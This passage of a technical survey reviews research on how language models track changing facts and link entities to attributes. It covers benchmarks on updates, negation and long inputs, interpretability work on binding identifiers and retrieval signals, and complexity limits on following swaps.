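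A hundred of these updates come to only about 500 words, a tiny fraction of what the models can read. Accuracy depends more on how many updates affect the answer than on the length of the input. On the main test, accuracy was 52.4% when one update affected the person in question, 32.2% with two, 21.5% with three and 18.2% with four or more. Hou and colleagues did not ask the models to write out their steps on the longer lists, so the 88.0% applies only to lists of three to seven updates. They ran the tests in October 2026, but the newest models they used date from late 2025.

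To test the effect of the number of entities, they wrote lists about twelve people and asked for the final scores of one, two or four of them. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 28.6% to 23.3%, and the wording of the question also changed between one person and several. A more informative control version redirected the updates to other people, so the correct answers were simply the starting scores. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 questions right in the control version and 4 of 60 in the original. It could find a person's score among twelve but usually failed to keep it up to date. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes in either version.

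Some small models failed even when a fact needed no updating. Nine of them gave 95 single-number answers about one person whose score had never changed, and 86 of those answers were wrong. A list full of other people's gains and losses was enough to make these models misreport an unchanged score.

In practice these factors usually occur together. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MCST, in which people pick up objects, hand them over and move around a grid. Its five levels range from two people and at most five actions to as many as eight people and 25 actions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 78.4% on the lowest level and 34.7% on the highest. Sar and colleagues describe a sudden drop at the third level, where the grid first appears, and suggest that models struggle to combine positions with possessions. Their results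 don't really support this, because GPT-4o lost between 9 and 13 points with each step up in level, and it lost more at the second level, which has no grid, than at the third. A test that varied only the number of actions gave a clearer result, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 74.2% with three to five actions to 35.1% with 18 to 25.

### Long inputs

All of these questions fit on a few pages, but an agent's history can fill hundreds. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens in *LEAPS*. They separate recall, where the answer is written in the input, from state tracking, where the model has to compute the answer from a series of changes. Six of their twelve tasks test state tracking, and for most of those six they also calculated how well a naive guess would do.

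| Task | What the model must give | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cups | The positions of three balls after many swaps of cups | Random cups |
| Coins | The number of coins in three piles after additions, removals and swaps | The starting numbers |
| Order book | How much of a new order on a market would trade, and at what average price | The quantity and price in the question |
| Model development | A valid next command for one of several parallel projects | – |
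| Code tracking | A few lines of a program after a series of edits | The original lines, which are always wrong |
| Reordered edits | The two consecutive edits that are in the wrong order | A random pair |

The coins task initially had the same flaw as the beakers task. Coins were added and removed equally often, so a model could do well by repeating the starting numbers. Yen and colleagues noticed this during development and gave each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink.

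The five commercial models in the study, which date from mid-2026 and include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect on recall at 512,000 tokens. On the tasks that involved tracking cups, coins and order books, they were often no better than the naive guess, and sometimes worse. Length therefore does little harm when the text states the answer, but much more when each additional page adds changes that the model has to combine.

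Yen and colleagues report each model's average over all six tasks in standard deviations from the mean for all models and lengths. The five commercial models scored between 1.9 and 2.1 at 8,000 tokens, and between 0.5 and 1.3 at 128,000. The naive guesses scored −0.2 and −0.4. The commercial models therefore did considerably worse at 128,000 tokens but were still tracking some of the facts.

The conditions were also stricter than those most agents work under. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, because they considered many real situations too unstructured for it. That is reasonable as a test of the model itself, but an agent with a programming tool could track the cups with a short script. They ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort, although a higher setting was available, and on only 50 samples per task because of the cost. With 50 right-or-wrong answers and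 a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so small differences between these models mean little.

Writing out steps, which helped so much on short lists, hurt performance on long ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B has a base version, which answers immediately, and a version trained to reason in writing first. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version scored 0.97 on the same scale and the base version 0.46. At 16,000 tokens, the reasoning version scored −0.23 and the base version 0.29, and at 128,000 they scored −0.93 and −0.20. Yen and colleagues had allowed about 16,000 tokens for reasoning. On long inputs, many models went through the operations one by one and used up that allowance before they could answer.

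Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens did not help, which Yen and colleagues take as evidence that more thinking is not enough. That may be too strong, since even 32,000 tokens is too few to copy out every change in an input four times as long. But the cups stand on a hundred separate tables and the question concerns only one, so about 99 in every 100 swaps are irrelevant, and a model that noted only the relevant ones would need far less space. This would not work for order books, because any order can affect what is left for the next.

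### Kinds of change

Some kinds of changes are harder to track than others, even when the number of changes is the same. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coins task from 10% to 90% of operations, the scores of four models fell by as much as half on short inputs. A model can total additions and removals in any order, but a swap changes which pile all the earlier additions belong to.

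Models also have trouble with actions that did not happen. If Emma picks up a book and later "does not place it on the shelf", she still has the book. Sar and colleagues compared matched stories with and without such sentences, and five models each scored 23 to 24 points lower on the stories with them. GPT-4o fell from 72.4% to 49.3%. In 47% of the errors they examined, the model had treated the negated action as if it had happened. People scored 94.3% overall, and only 11% of their errors were of this kind. An agent that made the same mistake would read "Daniel has not approved the invoice" as approval and pay the invoice.

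Writing out the reasoning helped only a little. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its overall MCST score from 54.2% to 58.1%, and explicit instructions to ignore negated actions raised it to 59.3%. In about a fifth of the failed attempts with written reasoning, the model identified an action as negated and then updated the state anyway. Notes can therefore preserve wrong intermediate results as well as correct ones. All 14 models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

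*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) is the most systematic comparison and the one with the newest models. Its benchmark, StateBench, contains four versions of each sequence that differ only in the kind of change, while the variables and the positions of the changes stay the same.

| Kind of change | In a program | At the charity |
|---|---|---|
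| None: the value is fixed | x = 4 | The hall's address |
| A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 | The workshop moves to 19 June |
| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 3 | Three more volunteers sign up |
| Two variables exchange values | x, y = y, x | Two speakers swap their slots |

With replacement, a model needs only the last assignment to a variable. With the other two kinds of change, an error anywhere in the sequence can carry through to the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from September 2026 or shortly before, did well on fixed values and replacements. On the two harder kinds, they fell to chance level once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Hou and colleagues had found a similar contrast on short lists with 2025 models, which got 90.0% right when each update simply assigned a new colour,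 place or status.

The transformer architecture may be part of the difficulty. The same study trained small models from scratch on sequences of up to 256 changes. The transformers learned replacement at those lengths but became unreliable on longer sequences, and they never fully learned exchanges, even at the training lengths. Networks that carry a running state from one token to the next learned exchanges at the training lengths and handled the other three kinds of change at every length tested. These limits apply to what a model can do in a single pass through the text, and a model that writes out its steps is not bound by them.

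The charity's agent has to track a changed date, which is the easier kind of change. If asked directly for the workshop date, a current model should be able to give 19 June even after a very long exchange, at least if the messages are as explicit as a line of code. That condition matters because the format can affect accuracy. StateBench presents each sequence in six formats, and some small models that were almost perfect on fixed values in one format were close to guessing when the same values appeared as cells in a spreadsheet. The director's messages are less regular than either format, and nobody asks the agent for the date before it books the coach.

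## How models link entities to their attributes

Before a model can follow a change, it has to link each thing to its attributes. Researchers have mostly studied this with short texts in which nothing changes, such as this one:

The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The next word should be "peach". The model can't produce it by copying an earlier phrase, because the words "Box 1 contains the" haven't appeared before. The activation at "peach" can't contain the name of the box either, because attention only covers earlier words and the box is named later in the sentence. The model therefore needs another way to connect the peach to its box.

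### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID. The apple and Box 0 share one identifier, and the peach and Box 1 share another. An identifier carries no information about fruit or boxes, only about which pair this is. To answer the question, the model takes the identifier of Box 1 and retrieves the fruit with the matching one. In this account, each activation is a sum:

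activation at "peach" = f(peach) + b(2)

Here f(peach) represents the fruit and b(2) marks the second pair. The model can compute b(2) before it reaches "Box 1", because that requires only one earlier fruit.

The account makes two predictions. One is factorisability, meaning each activation contains its own word and identifier and nothing else that affects the answer. Replacing the activation at "peach" with the activation at "plum", the second fruit in another text, should make the model answer "plum" for Box 1 and still answer "apple" for Box 0. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using their sentences about people and countries.

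The other prediction, position independence, is that the model should match identifiers wherever the words are in the text. The models in the study add position information separately in every attention layer, so the experimenters could change a token's apparent position without altering its activation. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people made almost no difference. Moving a country later made it a slightly more likely answer to every question, regardless of who lived there. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

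The most direct test changes only the identifiers. Averaging over many contexts cancels out the individual words and leaves an estimate of b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their identifiers without changing the countries. The table shows the share of answers correct according to the original text.

| Identifiers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
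|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The two people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of identifiers reversed the model's answers, and exchanging the other set as well restored them. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The model could also reason from the altered links. In a harder version of the task, it had to work out that Elizabeth lives in Paris and then find the colour the person living in Paris likes. Exchanging one set reduced a 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 75% to about 25%, and exchanging both restored it.

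The identifiers also seem to be fairly general. With three pairs, where guessing would score 33%, the model scored 88% with identifiers estimated from the same task, 80% with identifiers from sentences about fruit, and 71% with identifiers from sentences about coloured shapes. However, in a multiple-choice task, a 13-billion-parameter model stored each option's letter directly with its text and used no shared identifier.

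Models may learn such labels because memorising which words go together does not help when the pairings keep changing. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA and ABB. Swapping the internal representations of the roles A and B changed 5% of the answers in networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them in networks trained with 500 or more. Even networks without attention developed these representations. Li and Webb report that the diversity of the training data also affected whether binding identifiers emerged in a separate entity-attribute task.

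### A circuit of attention heads

Identifiers describe what the model stores, but not which parts of it do the work. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for those parts in Llama-7B. Each attention layer contains many heads, which are separate units that each copy their own information between tokens. The test used seven boxes and no changes, with the fruit or other object named before its box, as in the example above. Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of individual heads with output from unrelated texts and kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. They ended up with 72 heads in four groups, which process the example as follows:

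1. At the first "Box 1", the structure readers collect information about the clause "the peach is in Box 1".
2. At the second "Box 1", the position detectors pick up this information, which now indicates which pair in the list the question is about.
3. At the final "the", the position transmitters bring in the place of that pair.
4. Also at the final "the", the value fetchers use the place to direct attention to "peach" and copy the word from there.

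To test whether the position heads carry a place in the list, Prakash and colleagues used two texts that shared only a template. One puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The other asks about the third of three different boxes. Copying the output of the position heads from the second text into the first makes the model answer "cross", the third object in the first text. The evidence is weaker for the structure readers, because the same kind of test did not reveal what they carry. Their name comes from the tokens they attend to.

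With every other head's output set to its average, the circuit answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the whole model. Random sets of the same number of heads got almost none right. This comparison covers only total accuracy, so the circuit and the whole model may fail on different questions. The test also left in place the layers' other parts, which process each token separately.

The same model scored 98% on untouched boxes in the tests by Kim and colleagues. That score may be higher partly because the original boxes task uses similar wording in the opening description and the question, so the model can copy the answer.

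Versions of Llama-7B with further training on arithmetic scored 82% and used largely the same circuit, with additional heads. Copying the output of their value fetchers into the original model raised its performance to the same level. The extra training had apparently improved an existing mechanism rather than created a new one.

A circuit that tracks a pair's place in the list is consistent with position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt changed where a token appeared to be in the text, not the order of the pairs. A label for "the second pair" could serve as a binding identifier.

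### Looking back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the retrieval step in more detail and in larger models, including Llama-3-70B. A model processes a text before any questions about it appear. Carrying every fact forward to every later token would be wasteful, so the model leaves each fact where it is, with a label it can use to retrieve the fact at later tokens.

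In the boxes example, the word "peach" is the payload, and its label, "second fruit", is the address. The final "the" receives a copy of this label, which acts as a pointer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens, finds the match and copies the payload. An earlier lookback must first find the right pointer by matching the box in the question with the box in the list.

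The best evidence comes from short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. Asked what Carla's container holds, the model answers "coffee". In another story, Carla goes first and uses tea. The experimenters copied the activation at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer became "tea", so by then the activation contained the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The activation at those layers must have encoded something like "the first drink", which is beer in the coffee story.

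These stories have only two characters, and the analysis covers only questions that the model answered correctly, so it explains only how retrieval succeeds.

### Three ways to find the answer

A label like "second" is easy to tell from "first", but "ninth" and "tenth" may be harder to distinguish. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that place in the list is only one of three signals that models use:

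- The positional signal points to a place in the list, such as "the second pair".
- The lexical signal points to the pair that contains a particular word, such as "Box 1".
- The reflexive signal points directly to the answer's own token, "peach".

The reflexive signal is useful when the answer comes before the word used in the question, as "peach" comes before "Box 1" here. The activation at "peach" can't contain "Box 1", so the model can't find "peach" by searching directly for "Box 1". But the first "Box 1" can store a pointer back to "peach", so the model doesn't need to have found the answer already. The model copies that pointer from the first "Box 1" to the second, then to the end of the text, where it follows the pointer to "peach".

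Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate the three signals using pairs of texts in which each signal leads to a different answer. The first text might list the apple in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, the plum in Box 2 and the pear in Box 3, followed by a question about Box 3. The second lists, in this order, the apple in Box 1, the plum in Box 0, the peach in Box 2 and the pear in Box 3, followed by a question about Box 0. They copy the activation at the last token from the second text into the first, just before the layer where retrieval begins.

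| What the copied activation points to | Resulting answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair | peach |
| The pair with Box 0 | apple |
| The token "plum" | plum |
| None of these | pear |

The answer "plum" is ambiguous because the copied activation might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used an answer that did not appear in the first text. The model did not give that answer, as expected if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the activation from one layer later, the model did give that answer.

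With 20 groups, the positional signal almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were close to the place it indicated but off by one or more. The other two signals had more influence there. The reflexive signal was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical signal when it came last.

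This U-shaped pattern appeared in all nine models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments covered ten tasks, but only two models did all ten, and the other seven did two each.

### How well the combined model predicts answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that predicts the model's answer from the three signals. The score for the entity in group i is

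Yᵢ = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u(l) · [i = l] + v(r) · [i = r]

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p, so that it can be wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each add to the score of a single group. The weights w, u and v and the shape of σ come from fitting the formula to data. A final step turns the scores into probabilities.

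The researchers fitted the formula to 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of p, l and r, and compared its predictions with the probabilities that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave after the interventions. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each value in the table is an average over the answer's three possible positions in its group.

| Prediction | Similarity to the model's probabilities |
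|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive signals only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the formula's score of 0.95 and the 0.44 scored by the earlier view that models retrieve by position alone. That comparison is a bit unfair to the earlier view, because most of the gap comes from assuming that the position is exact. When a bell curve replaces the exact position, position alone scores 0.76. The formula also did well for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring between 0.92 and 0.95 on two tasks.

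The 0.95 measures how closely the formula matches average probabilities after an experimenter has made the signals disagree, not the share of answers it predicts. In ordinary text, all three signals point to the same entity. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them agree, the model consistently chose the entity they pointed to. A weak positional signal is therefore not an error in itself. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found the same U-shape in a small Gemma model with lists of ten groups, which still answered more than 98% of the questions correctly.

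Text length also matters, though apparently less than the number of entities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the list of 20, and the positional signal still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal also weakened. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

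### When the link exists but the answer is wrong

Models sometimes answer wrongly even though their activations contain the right link. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word that stood for an obligation. After 64 random tokens, the model had to name the obligation for one of the nouns. When a model got this wrong, a probe could still read the right obligation from its activations about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight, so for most of the errors there is no sign that the right link was available.

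When the probe disagreed with the model, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted the activation towards the probe's choice. This raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average across eight models, though by less than one point for the largest, which was already 89% accurate. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The probe did little better than guessing when a later instruction had overwritten the link.

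Distance alone can cause errors in small models. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave one key the value "apple" and a later key the value "banana", with filler after each, and asked for the first key's value. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 such questions right. Repeating the correct pair close to the question raised this to 399. Repeating a fact is easy, but someone must know in advance which fact the model will need. Gemma and Llama models of similar size did better at the same distances, so the weakness is partly specific to Qwen2.5-3B.

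### A fact from the middle of a long history

Suppose the charity's agent has collected quotes from twenty caterers, each with a price and a cancellation deadline, and now needs the ninth caterer's deadline. The experiments above used short, static texts and open models that answered immediately, so applying their results to this agent is an inference.

If the same mechanisms are at work, the positional signal for the ninth caterer will be weak, and the agent will depend mostly on the caterer's name. When it makes a mistake, it should tend to give the eighth or tenth caterer's deadline rather than the first's. Errors should also be more likely if the invoice uses a different name from the quote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when the lexical or reflexive signal pointed to something absent from the text, the model fell back on position, with errors scattered around the right place. An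 agent that connects the two names would avoid the errors caused by the mismatch.

The prediction for rules is less clear. If the director has sent a list of who approves what, such as the treasurer for deposits and the secretary for contracts, the agent might confuse neighbouring entries in the same way. But a single rule about payments, halfway through a long history, has no similar entries next to it. The questions in all these experiments also name the entity the model has to look up, whereas an invoice doesn't mention the rule.

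The effect on direct questions is probably small for current commercial models, because such models recalled stated facts well in tests by Yen and colleagues. An agent can also search its history or write out the relevant entry before acting on it. Either step puts the fact near the end of the context, where the positional signal is strong.

Agents confuse entities, but not necessarily for these reasons. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes agents that always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong thing, for instance by emailing the wrong person called Alex or deleting one of several old launch plans. These requests were ambiguous or involved similar names, and the agents could have made the same mistakes with a very short history. To test whether position matters, researchers could move the same quote to the beginning, middle and end of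 an agent's history, keep the other nineteen the same, and check whether the wrong deadlines come from neighbouring quotes.

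## How models work out a state after several changes

Suppose five people, A to E, are due to speak at the charity's workshop in that order. A message says to swap the speakers in slots 1 and 2, and a later one says to swap those in slots 2 and 3. The order is now B, C, A, D, E. If the messages had come in the opposite order, it would be C, A, B, D, E. A model that can link each speaker to their original slot still has to work out how the swaps changed those links.

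A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of things. In mathematics, finding the combined effect of a sequence of permutations is called a word problem. Current models failed to follow swaps, which are permutations, among other changes in long inputs.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

Applying eight swaps one at a time takes eight steps, and a transformer that did one step per layer would soon run out of layers. But two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, which can be worked out without knowing the starting order. The table combines eight swaps in this way. Each entry is the order that the messages covered so far would produce from A B C D E.

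| Swaps of slots | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | B C A D E | B C D E A | E A C D B |
| 3 and 4, then 4 and 5 | A B D E C | | |
| 1 and 3, then 2 and 5 | C E A D B | D E B C A | |
| 3 and 5, then 1 and 4 | D B E A C | | |

In round 2, for example, "A B D E C" means that the speakers in the first two slots stay put, the speaker in slot 4 moves to slot 3, the one in slot 5 moves to slot 4, and the one in slot 3 moves to slot 5. Applying that to B C A D E gives B C D E A. All the combinations within a round can happen at the same time, so one layer could in principle do a whole round. Sixteen swaps take four rounds, and a thousand take ten.

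Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues prove a matching lower limit in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024). A transformer needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers, rounded up, to follow a chain of n changes that each depend on the one before. For eight swaps that is four layers, one more than the number of rounds in the table, because the model must also apply the result to the starting order. The proof assumes that attention cannot skip links in the chain. To test the formula, they trained small transformers on lists of numbers that point back to earlier numbers, in chains of up to 15 links. For 15 links, the formula predicts four layers. Models with one, two and three layers reached 50%, 78% and 91% accuracy, and reaching 100% took four or five layers.

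### The limits of a single pass

Complexity theory has a more general version of this limit. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that count how many of their inputs are on. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but only at a polynomial rate. In NC¹, the number of layers may also grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that whatever a transformer computes in one pass lies in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the two classes differ, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve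 the five-speaker problem at every length in a single pass.

Theorists generally assume that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The difficulty also depends on the number of objects. With three speakers, the problem is in TC⁰, because every rearrangement of them combines a flip and a rotation, and a circuit can count flips and rotations without going through them one after another.

The limit applies to sequences of unbounded length, so it has little bearing on ten swaps. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, has 32 layers. Even if each round in the table took four layers, that would be enough for eight rounds, or 256 swaps. Tracking gains and losses is easier still, since sums lie in TC⁰, yet many models failed at it in short tests. Those errors must come from what the models learned, because a transformer could in theory answer such questions correctly.

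There are several ways past the limit. The number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The model can also write down intermediate results, so that total computation grows with the amount it writes. Tang and colleagues cite several theoretical studies to this effect, and it is consistent with the large gains models make on short lists of updates when they write out their steps.

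A third way is recurrence, the use of a running state, as in the small networks that learned exchanges in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Their design, Gated DeltaNet, stores the state in a matrix S and updates it at every token:

Sₜ = α(I − βkkᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ

Here k marks the place in memory, v is the new value to store there, I is the identity matrix, and α sets how much of the old memory survives. With β = 1, the bracket erases whatever is stored at k, so the network can write 19 June over 12 June. If the design allows β to go up to 2, the bracket can also exchange two entries. For a memory with two slots, k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2 give

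I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which is the matrix that swaps the two rows. In theory, a network of this kind can follow any rearrangement of a finite set at any length. In practice, small networks trained directly on swaps, with β allowed up to 2, stayed accurate to about ten times the training length. Those limited to β ≤ 1 began to fail as soon as the sequences were longer than in training.

A model whose architecture can track swaps doesn't necessarily learn to track them. The same study tested a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on ordinary text and code, that combines attention with recurrent layers of the more capable kind. It did no better than guessing on swap sequences of any length.

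This kind of tracking comes up outside puzzles too. The study also counted the steps in short Python programs from a code benchmark at which a changed variable could alter the final output. Many programs had very few such steps, as with the workshop date, but many others had a great many, as with the speakers.

### What models learn from practice

Li and colleagues studied which method a transformer uses when it learns to track rearrangements. They trained small open models, mainly a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after every rearrangement. Some had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from scratch.

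They found two methods. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence in rounds, much as in the table. The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the rearrangement, which is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. This is easy because the model only has to count. The eight swaps in the table make an even rearrangement, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five speakers. The model then uses rounds of combination to find the right order among the rest.

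Probing each layer is one way to tell the methods apart. In both kinds of model, the share of positions at which a probe could read the correct order grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the stretch of rearrangements the model has combined. If the model applied one rearrangement per layer, the growth would have been linear. In models with the shortcut, a second probe could read the parity in the early layers, long before the order could be read, while in the others it could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all.

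Li and colleagues also used two sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement and so end in different orders. They ran the second sequence, but at one layer replaced the activations for all tokens up to a certain point with those from the first sequence, and checked whether the model gave the first sequence's answer. At deeper layers, they had to replace the activations for exponentially more tokens, because the effect of the first rearrangement had already spread that far. Models with the shortcut also had a middle region where the replacement brought back part of the answer but not its parity.

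As sequences grew longer than those in training, models that used the shortcut kept getting the parity of the answer right for some time after they began to get the order wrong. Models that didn't use it began to get both wrong at the same length, but they usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the models that did.

Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, but a preliminary round of training on parity alone switched them to the other method. None of the models appeared to work step by step, and none used the constant-depth solution that exists for three objects.

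Li and colleagues caution that a model could show the expected signs of an algorithm without implementing it exactly. They also leave open whether models use similar algorithms for situations described in ordinary language.

### Waiting for the question

Evidence from ordinary language suggests a different strategy. Tang and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B on the boxes task, for which the models had no special training. Their texts end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of probes at the final "the" to read which box each object was in, and another to read only whether each object was in the box named in that phrase.

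A text mentions only a few of the 100 possible objects, so a probe that always answered "absent" would look very accurate. Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the mentioned objects separately. On these, the global probes for CodeLlama stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The 0.9 overstates how well these probes find objects, because most of the correct answers are "absent" even on this measure. They found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they identified as being in the box were actually there.

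If the model had built up a full account of the boxes' contents while reading, probes should find some of it before the question. Tang and colleagues probed the full stop after the last operation and got worse results there. They also probed the box number in each operation, where the model could have stored that box's contents so far. For CodeLlama, these probes found 29% of the objects present, and 13% of the objects they reported were actually in the box. For the 70B model, the figures were 51% and 15%.

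Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant pieces from the whole text in parallel when the question identifies the relevant box, rather than replaying the changes one layer after another. Suppose Box 1 first holds a peach, then also a watch, then also an apple. If the model replayed these changes, a probe for the earliest contents should do best in an earlier layer than a probe for the final ones. Instead, the probes' accuracy rose in about the same layers for all the states, though it was lower for the earlier ones.

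This differs from the pairwise combination that Li and colleagues found, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions is the reason. "Put the watch into Box 1" includes both the object and the box, so the model can find the answer in the text, while "Swap slots 2 and 3" leaves out who is in either slot.

The probe results are not conclusive, because a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The probes also used a format in which the models did not track at their best. In that format, CodeLlama gave complete answers to between 1% and 23% of questions, depending on the number of changes to the box, and the 70B model to between 26% and 56%. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 70B model's range rose to between 57% and 91%. The probes did not cover that second format, and a model that tracks well might keep more of a record.

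Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reach a similar conclusion about swaps in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. The model could rewrite both links at the swap. Or it could leave them alone and redirect the search when the question comes. If the pairs have the identifiers 0, 1 and 2, redirection amounts to a rule:

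ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

When asked about Box R, the model converts identifier 0 to 1 and retrieves the object linked to 1 in the opening description.

Evidence from replacing activations favoured redirection. Replacing the activation at the full stop after the swap with one from a text with a different outcome shifted the answer for only one box, Oh and Demberg found. The same replacement at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, for all three boxes. Information about the sock also travelled directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated Box R. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the questions right, while random sets of 38 got 34%, about the same as guessing.

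The evidence that models redirect by matching identifiers is less consistent. In Gemma 2 9B, Oh and Demberg moved attention to the wrong pair in 47% of cases by changing the identifier that the model was looking up, and in 31% by changing the identifiers stored in the text. When they changed both, attention moved to the wrong pair in only 12% of cases. The two changes should mostly cancel out like this if the model compares the identifiers. This pattern was weak in Gemma 3 12B. In the Llama models, changing the identifier that the model was looking up had almost no effect, and the two changes didn't cancel out.

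Redirection is easy after a single swap, but after eight it means following one slot back through the messages. To find out who now speaks first, a reader of the table must see that the last swap brought that person from slot 4 and the fourth swap had brought them there from slot 5. No earlier swap touched slot 5, so the answer is E. Only these two swaps affect the answer, but a model that gathers every message about slot 1 at once would miss the fourth, which mentions slots 4 and 5 and is relevant only because of the last swap.

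### Adding, removing and moving

Tang and colleagues also examined how the models handle each kind of operation in the boxes task. The models process an added object much like one in the opening description. For "Put the watch into Box 1", CodeLlama uses groups of attention heads with the same roles as in static binding, and these heads pass on the object's place in the text in the same form. The heads that first attach the object to its box are almost entirely different, but the model still worked fairly well when Tang and colleagues swapped those heads' outputs between the two circuits. CodeLlama had more trouble combining the added object with the box's original contents. After a single addition, it listed the complete contents only about 19% of the time, and usually gave only the original objects or only the new one.

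After an object is removed from a box, the model has to leave it out when it lists the box's contents. Tang and colleagues compared the scores that CodeLlama gives to possible answers with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the jar's score rose much less, so the jar fell in the ranking. The jar also fell, though less, when the question was about a different box.

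They then looked for a signal that marks the jar as removed. Probes found one at the word "jar" and another at the box number. Erasing the signal at "jar" in an early layer made the model include the jar in its answer again, whereas erasing the signal at the box number had no effect. The model was therefore using a tag that marks the jar as removed without specifying which box it left, which Tang and colleagues call global removal. The standard test doesn't reveal this because no object in it is ever in two boxes. The signal at the box number would be more precise, but it fades as more operations follow, while the signal at the object stays fairly steady.

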